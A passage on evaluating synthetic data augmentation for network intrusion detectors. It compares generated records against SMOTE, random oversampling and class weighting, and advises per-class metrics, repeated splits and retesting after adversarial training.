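        real flows only
        real flows, with rare classes weighted more heavily
        real flows + random copies of rare attacks
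        real flows + SMOTE records
        real flows + generated records
    train the same type of detector
    set its threshold for 1% false alarms on benign validation flows

run every detector once on the real test set
```

It is essential to compare generated records with simpler alternatives. SMOTE achieved most of the same gain in the web-attack study, and AMD-GAN's lead over SMOTEENN could be due to chance. If generated records do no better than random copies or class weights, they are not worth the extra training time and risk of error.

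The results should include the number of real attacks of each kind in the test, and the recall and precision for each class. A change from 79% to 82% means little when it represents one attack out of 40. Repeating the procedure with different splits would show how much of a gain is due to chance, and using a second dataset would show whether the gain depends on one laboratory's traffic.

After adversarial training, a detector needs another test with alterations made by a different method, preferably one that searches for weaknesses in the retrained detector. Marking every generated row and recording its generator and source data lets the operator remove the affected rows and retrain if some of the source data turn out to be mislabelled or corrupt.
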